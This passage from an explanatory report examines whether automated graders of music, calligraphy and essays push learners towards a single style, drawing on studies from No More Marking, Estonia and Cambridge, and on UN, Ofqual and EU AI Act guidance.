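A quick reciter who holds short vowels for 0.2 seconds and a long one for 0.8 gets a relative length of 4. So does a slow reciter whose vowels last 0.3 and 1.2 seconds. If the rule requires four counts, the grader accepts both, so reciters can choose their own pace.

Reciters have much more freedom in melody. In the elaborate style of public recitation, they improvise within traditional melodic modes, and admirers value how a great reciter responds to the meaning of a verse. A program that compared the whole performance with a famous reciter's recording would therefore penalise improvisation. Checking only words and pronunciation would avoid this, though pupils might spend less time on melody if it didn't count towards their grade.

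Exact traditions are hard to separate from variable ones because a single performance can contain both fixed and variable parts. The developer has to ask practitioners which parts may vary and who may vary them.

### The guqin and Chinese calligraphy

In guqin music, a grader could turn something the tradition leaves open into a fixed rule. The old notation specifies which string to pluck, where to press it and which technique to use, but usually leaves out the rhythm. Players who revive a piece from an old score work out the rhythm themselves, in a process called *dapu* that can take months. Two players can follow every instruction in the same score and produce noticeably different music.

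Guqin players in China can now take graded exams, as players of the guzheng and erhu do. Exam books usually add modern notation with a rhythm, which makes a piece easier to learn. An examiner may know other versions and accept them, but a program like SmartMusic, which checks the timing of each note, would need one rhythm to compare with the student's. If it took that rhythm from the exam book, it would mark other interpretations as mistakes even though the original score permits them.

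A developer could avoid this by checking only pitch and technique, which the old notation does specify. The grader would then measure less of the performance, but its measurements would be closer to what the tradition requires. That seems a good tradeoff for advanced players, though beginners might still need help with rhythm.

UNESCO added Chinese calligraphy to its list in 2009, and China also has graded exams in it. The listing did not settle the dispute between admirers of Tian Yingzhang's regular characters and professionals who want more expression. Both groups belong to the community that practises calligraphy, and the ethical principles provide no way to choose between them. Tian's admirers far outnumber the professionals, so a vote would probably favour the neater style. The professionals could reply that protecting diversity means protecting work that most people dislike.

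Grading everyone by one side's standard would be hard to reconcile with the principles. A developer could more easily defend a program that claimed only to teach Tian's style, because its scores wouldn't be judgments on calligraphy as a whole. But if schools adopted the program for all their pupils, that limited claim would do little to protect other styles.

### What the UN and UNESCO have said about AI

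In *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, Xanthaki (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights, warns that AI promotes homogenization. She argues that AI models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data and so reinforce the most common styles. She also blames machine translation for the gradual loss of regional and social variation in language.

One of its examples concerns Indian classical music. Xanthaki writes that AI tools can't reproduce the tiny differences in pitch that carry much of the music's emotion. The claim relies on a submission from a research centre and comes without measurements. It is also about generating music, whereas a grader has to recognise when a student meant to sing a subtle ornament.

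Xanthaki's section on cultural diversity deals with software that generates, translates or recommends works, not with graders. But Xanthaki also warns that predictive and decision-making systems tend to reinforce existing inequalities, and an automated grader is such a system. The report's remedies would therefore apply to graders too. Xanthaki wants the affected communities to participate, people to evaluate AI tools, and governments to require an assessment of the effects on human rights before anyone deploys a model. Before an exam board adopts a music grader, such an assessment could include testing whether the grader marks regional styles fairly.

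These recommendations rest partly on a different treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in which states undertook to respect the freedom needed for creative activity. That gives Xanthaki's argument a firmer legal basis than the aspirational principles on heritage. But it is unclear whether a low mark for an unusual performance restricts that freedom, since a student can usually still play as they like outside the exam. The argument that it does would be stronger if the mark decided who could teach or perform professionally.

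Xanthaki also worries in the report that AI will take over the repetitive work through which people learn a craft, and so interrupt the passing on of skills. This applies less to graders, because a practice app makes students do more of that work. The danger is instead that students will repeat the same version too often.

A September 2025 report by UNESCO's expert group on AI and culture called for action against "algorithmic homogenisation" and the dominance of large platforms, according to *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*, a summary by NEMO, a network of European museum organisations. Education is one of the report's seven themes, but the summary doesn't mention grading.

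The group also warned about "model collapse", in which AI systems trained on AI-generated material lose the ability to produce varied, high-quality work. *The Risks of "Cultural Invisibility" in the Age of AI* (Crismani, 2025) quotes the group's concern that this could further marginalise cultures and languages that are already underrepresented in the data. Something similar could happen to a grader if its developer kept retraining it on performances by students who had practised with earlier versions.

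Both reports focus mostly on the AI that audiences encounter, such as image generators and streaming platforms. Audiences can ignore a generated song or find music elsewhere, but a candidate who needs a certificate to teach the guqin has to satisfy whichever grader the exam board uses. An automated grader could therefore have more influence over how that person plays, even though it is less visible.

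## Which ways of grading leave room for variety?

Graders leave the most room for variety if they don't score style, or if they accept several styles as equally good. The two most-studied alternatives, comparative judgement and machine marking with a human decision, are mainly meant to save time and make marks more consistent. The studies below measured how well these methods agree with human markers, but not whether students' work stayed varied.

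### Choosing the better of two works

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two works and picks the better one without giving either a mark. Judges do this for many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. One common model, Bradley–Terry, gives each work a strength, s:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose essay A beats essay B in 75% of comparisons, and B beats C in 80%. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is four times as strong as C, so their strengths could be 12, 4 and 1. The model predicts that A would beat C in 12 out of 13 comparisons, or 92%, even if no judge ever compared the two.

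Comparative judgement doesn't need a detailed scoring guide, so teachers have no checklist to drill. But pupils can still notice what kind of essay wins and copy it. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* points out that chatbot developers also collect choices between pairs of answers. Tuning a model on people's preferences seems to have made essays written with InstructGPT more alike. If most judges share a taste, comparative judgement won't protect the styles they dislike.

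Work that divides the judges ends up in the middle of the ranking. Suppose half of them always prefer an unusual essay, D, and the other half always reject it. D wins half its comparisons with each of A, B and C, so the model places it about level with B. But an essay as strong as B should beat A only 25% of the time and C 80% of the time. An exam body could look for mismatches like this and discuss those essays separately, although it would need many comparisons of each essay to rule out chance.

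### AI judges at No More Marking

No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, began offering AI judges in 2025. By early 2026 it had used them on nearly half a million pieces of writing by pupils aged 5 to 16, according to its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). The company recommends that AI make 90% of the decisions, which still lets people see each piece twice.

Christodoulou and Wheadon, two of No More Marking's leaders, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that the company's AI judges agree with human judges on 82–83% of decisions about creative writing, while two people agree on about 85%. The company had less success when it asked AI for marks instead of comparisons. According to its *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, those marks had a correlation of only 0.5 between one assessment and the next, while human comparative judgement routinely reaches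 0.7 or more.

High overall agreement could hide poor judgment of a rare style. If 2% of essays are in that style, about 4% of random pairs include at least one of them. An AI judge that agreed with people on 85% of the other pairs, but did no better than chance on these, would still agree with them on 83.6% of all pairs. The company's figures neither show that this happened nor rule it out.

In one assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds, nearly half the schools chose AI judges. Both groups of schools averaged 493, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 with human ones. The AI judges may have been more consistent, since random error spreads scores out. They may also have given less credit to outstanding writing, which would weaken the incentive to attempt it. The schools weren't assigned at random, so their pupils may have differed too.

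A more direct threat to unusual writing comes before judging, when software transcribes the pupils' handwriting. The company admits that the software sometimes "improves" the text by adding sense that wasn't there. It has a system to catch these errors, but if the system missed one, the AI judges could read an ordinary sentence where the pupil had written a deliberately odd one.

Christodoulou can't find a systematic way to game the AI judges. But she and Wheadon say that AI still struggles with responses unlike those in its training data. They also haven't yet studied whether teaching changes once pupils know that AI is judging them.

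### Leaving the final decision to a person

Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams onto computers, and Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested whether LLMs could help mark the essays. They used 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade essays from a 2024 trial exam. Two people had scored each essay from 0 to 3 on nine qualities, for a maximum of 27 points. The models saw the same rubric but no scored examples:

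| Model | Grade | Average difference from human score | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 0.00 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | +0.46 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | +1.71 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | −1.11 | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | −3.66 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | +1.73 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | +4.68 | 36% |

The researchers set the bottom of the human range by adding up the lower of the two human marks for each quality, and the top by adding up the higher marks. Both people's totals always fall within this range, so a model whose total falls outside it a third of the time is noticeably less reliable than either of them. The paper's conclusion that the models always stayed within the human range contradicts its own figures.

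The models could also reward writing to the rubric more generously than people do. Karjus and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the grading criteria and had it write 20 twelfth-grade essays, then grade them. It gave 19 of them full marks. The two human graders had given students full marks in only nine of their 1,528 gradings. GPT-4.1 was grading its own essays, though, so it may have favoured its own style.

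Karjus and colleagues propose two ways to keep people in charge. A machine could replace one of the two human markers, with a third person settling large disagreements, or it could score everything first so that people can concentrate on doubtful cases. These designs create different incentives. Suppose half of each of the three pianists' marks comes from a machine that compares their tempo with a standard one, and half from a human judge who ignores tempo. With c equal to k, the gap between the slowest and fastest players shrinks from 40 to about 27, compared with 20 when the machine marks alone. If the machine only chose which performances needed a second human judge, the players would have no direct reason to change tempo.

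The human decision also has to be independent of the AI's. In a 2026 pilot of practice exams at 14 secondary schools, No More Marking had AI judge all the open-ended answers while teachers marked a sample without seeing the AI's marks. A senior marker could overrule the AI. But the system also flagged teachers whose marks were far from the AI's, and department heads shared reports on the precision of their staff's marking. A teacher who values unusual writing might look imprecise in such a report and learn to mark more like the AI.

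### Accepting more than one style

A grader with several reference styles can preserve the differences between them, but only if it combines them in the right way. Suppose one expert's ideal tempo is 60 beats per minute and another's is 100. Averaging their penalties gives

½(x − 60)² + ½(x − 100)² = (x − 80)² + 400

The 400 is the same for everyone, so performers face the same incentive as with a single standard of 80, a tempo neither expert wants. If the grader instead counted only the smaller penalty, it would work like the two piano competitions with different standards. The slow and fast players could keep their tempos, but the middle player would still have to move towards one of those tempos. This design therefore protects established styles better than mixtures or new ones.

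Candidates should probably name their style in advance. Otherwise, in the example of the two schools of chant, a grader that accepts the closest match would pass a student from the six-beat school who mistakenly stopped after two beats, because that matches the other school's style.

A grader with five references might lead performers to form five clusters, much as Irish dancers settled on a few popular versions once the Commission accepted regional ones. That would still be more varied than the one cluster a single reference might produce, and the developer could add references as practitioners proposed them.

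### Sending unusual work to people

AI graders seem to need human help most with the best and worst work. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading AI systems on more than 750 student essays. The systems gave the same degree class as human markers only about half the time, and often misjudged the essays at both extremes. They also gave higher marks to longer essays with complex sentences and a wide vocabulary, so a brilliant but plainly written essay could lose marks.

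An exam body can't easily find such essays by comparing two AI graders, because in the Cambridge study one system's marks agreed more closely with another system's than with people's. Texas instead looks for slang, other unusual features and low-confidence marks. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recordings are in a regional style, and software sends 140 of them to human markers, along with 5% of the rest. People would mark 630 recordings, and the software alone would mark the other 60 regional ones. A random 10% check of the software's marks would include only about six of those 60, too few to show whether it marked them fairly.

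This design helps only if the human markers appreciate the unusual work. It also helps more if students know about it, because a student who expects a machine to mark down a regional style may never submit work in that style.

### Feedback on technique, without a mark

Software could also check technique and leave the grade to a teacher. A piano app might report wrong notes and uneven scales but not assess tempo or phrasing. The app would then not mark students down for phrasing a melody in their own way.

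Software can still influence pupils when it gives no score. Those who used eRevise followed its advice closely. Feedback on technique is safest where practitioners agree on what counts as an error, such as a misspelled word, and riskier for accent or ornament, where the "error" may be another community's normal practice.

### How to audit for standardization

An exam body could save a random sample of responses each year, including some from before it introduced the software. It could then calculate the average difference between pairs of responses, as in the proposed experiment with piano students. At least one task should stay the same every year, since a new question can change how varied the answers are. The spread of scores can't replace this measure, because a thousand identical essays and a thousand very different ones could all score 4. The exam body would also need a comparison group,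 such as candidates whose work people still mark.

The exam body could also test the software on pairs of works that differ in style but not in quality. Experts would first agree that, say, two ways of ornamenting a melody deserve the same mark, and the software would then score both. If the differences in score had a standard deviation of one point, 100 pairs would be enough to estimate the average penalty for a style to within about 0.2 points. The exam body should repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the software.

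Finally, the exam body could publish the software's average error for each style, since an overall average would barely reflect errors on a rare style. For this check, human markers should grade every work in a rare style, because a small random sample would contain few such works.

### What England's exam regulator wants

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, doesn't allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) adds that agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that a grader is valid.

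The paper covers part of the audit described above. It stresses evaluating fairness, because studies have found that AI marking performs differently across demographic groups. It also recommends that exam bodies investigate and monitor harmful washback, including gaming, and any narrowing of what an exam measures. But candidates' answers can become more alike while an exam keeps measuring the same qualities, so monitoring what it measures wouldn't replace tracking the variety of answers. The paper is a working paper, so it doesn't bind exam boards as Ofqual's rules do.

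Williamson sees promise in using AI to check human marking. A person would still decide the mark, but the check could make markers more uniform if it treated every unusual mark as a mistake.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which subjects them to strict requirements on risk management, data, transparency, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include software whose marks count towards a final grade. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, involving a person doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk class. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

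Feedback tools generally fall outside the high-risk class. The Commission gives the example of a program that corrects students' intonation, rhythm and accent, provided that teachers don't use the results for grades. Yet such a program could push learners towards a single accent. A music practice program like MakeMusic Cloud could fall inside or outside that class, depending on whether the teacher counts the percentage score it gives towards the final grade.

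The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates for graders in education:

| System | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| New high-risk grader | From 2 December 2027 |
| Grader already in use by then | Only after a significant change in its design |
| Grader intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

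Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for and correct biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A grader that marked down an ethnic minority's style of singing might well break this rule, but one that pushed every candidate towards the same phrasing probably wouldn't if it treated all groups alike.

### What it would cost

Human marking is expensive, which is why Texas turned to software. Karjus and colleagues spent only about $20 to have GPT-4.1 score all the ninth-grade essays. Comparative judgement also takes time without AI. If people see each essay twice when they make 10% of the decisions, they would see it about 20 times if they made all of them. Each decision compares two essays, so that is ten decisions per essay. No More Marking reports that a decision takes about 30 seconds, so people would need about 83 hours to judge 1,000 essays,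 or about 8 hours if AI made 90% of the decisions.

More human marking can also delay results and make them less consistent. In Estonia's existing exam, two people mark each twelfth-grade essay, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of essays needed a third reader. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% got a higher score, although students who appeal usually have a reason to expect one. Williamson notes that freer tasks make consistency even harder to achieve because they produce a wider range of answers. An exam body that wants variety may have to accept more disputes about marks.

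People are biased too. No More Marking attributes most of its large disagreements between people and AI to human bias against untidy handwriting. The company itself decided which side was right, but in the largest disagreement described in its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, a typed copy showed that a hard-to-read piece was good. Typing up essays before people judge them would remove that bias, at some extra cost.

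Williamson also warns that exam bodies could lose expertise if people do less marking. A body that sends only unusual work to people would still need markers who have read enough ordinary work to tell unusual work from work that is merely bad.
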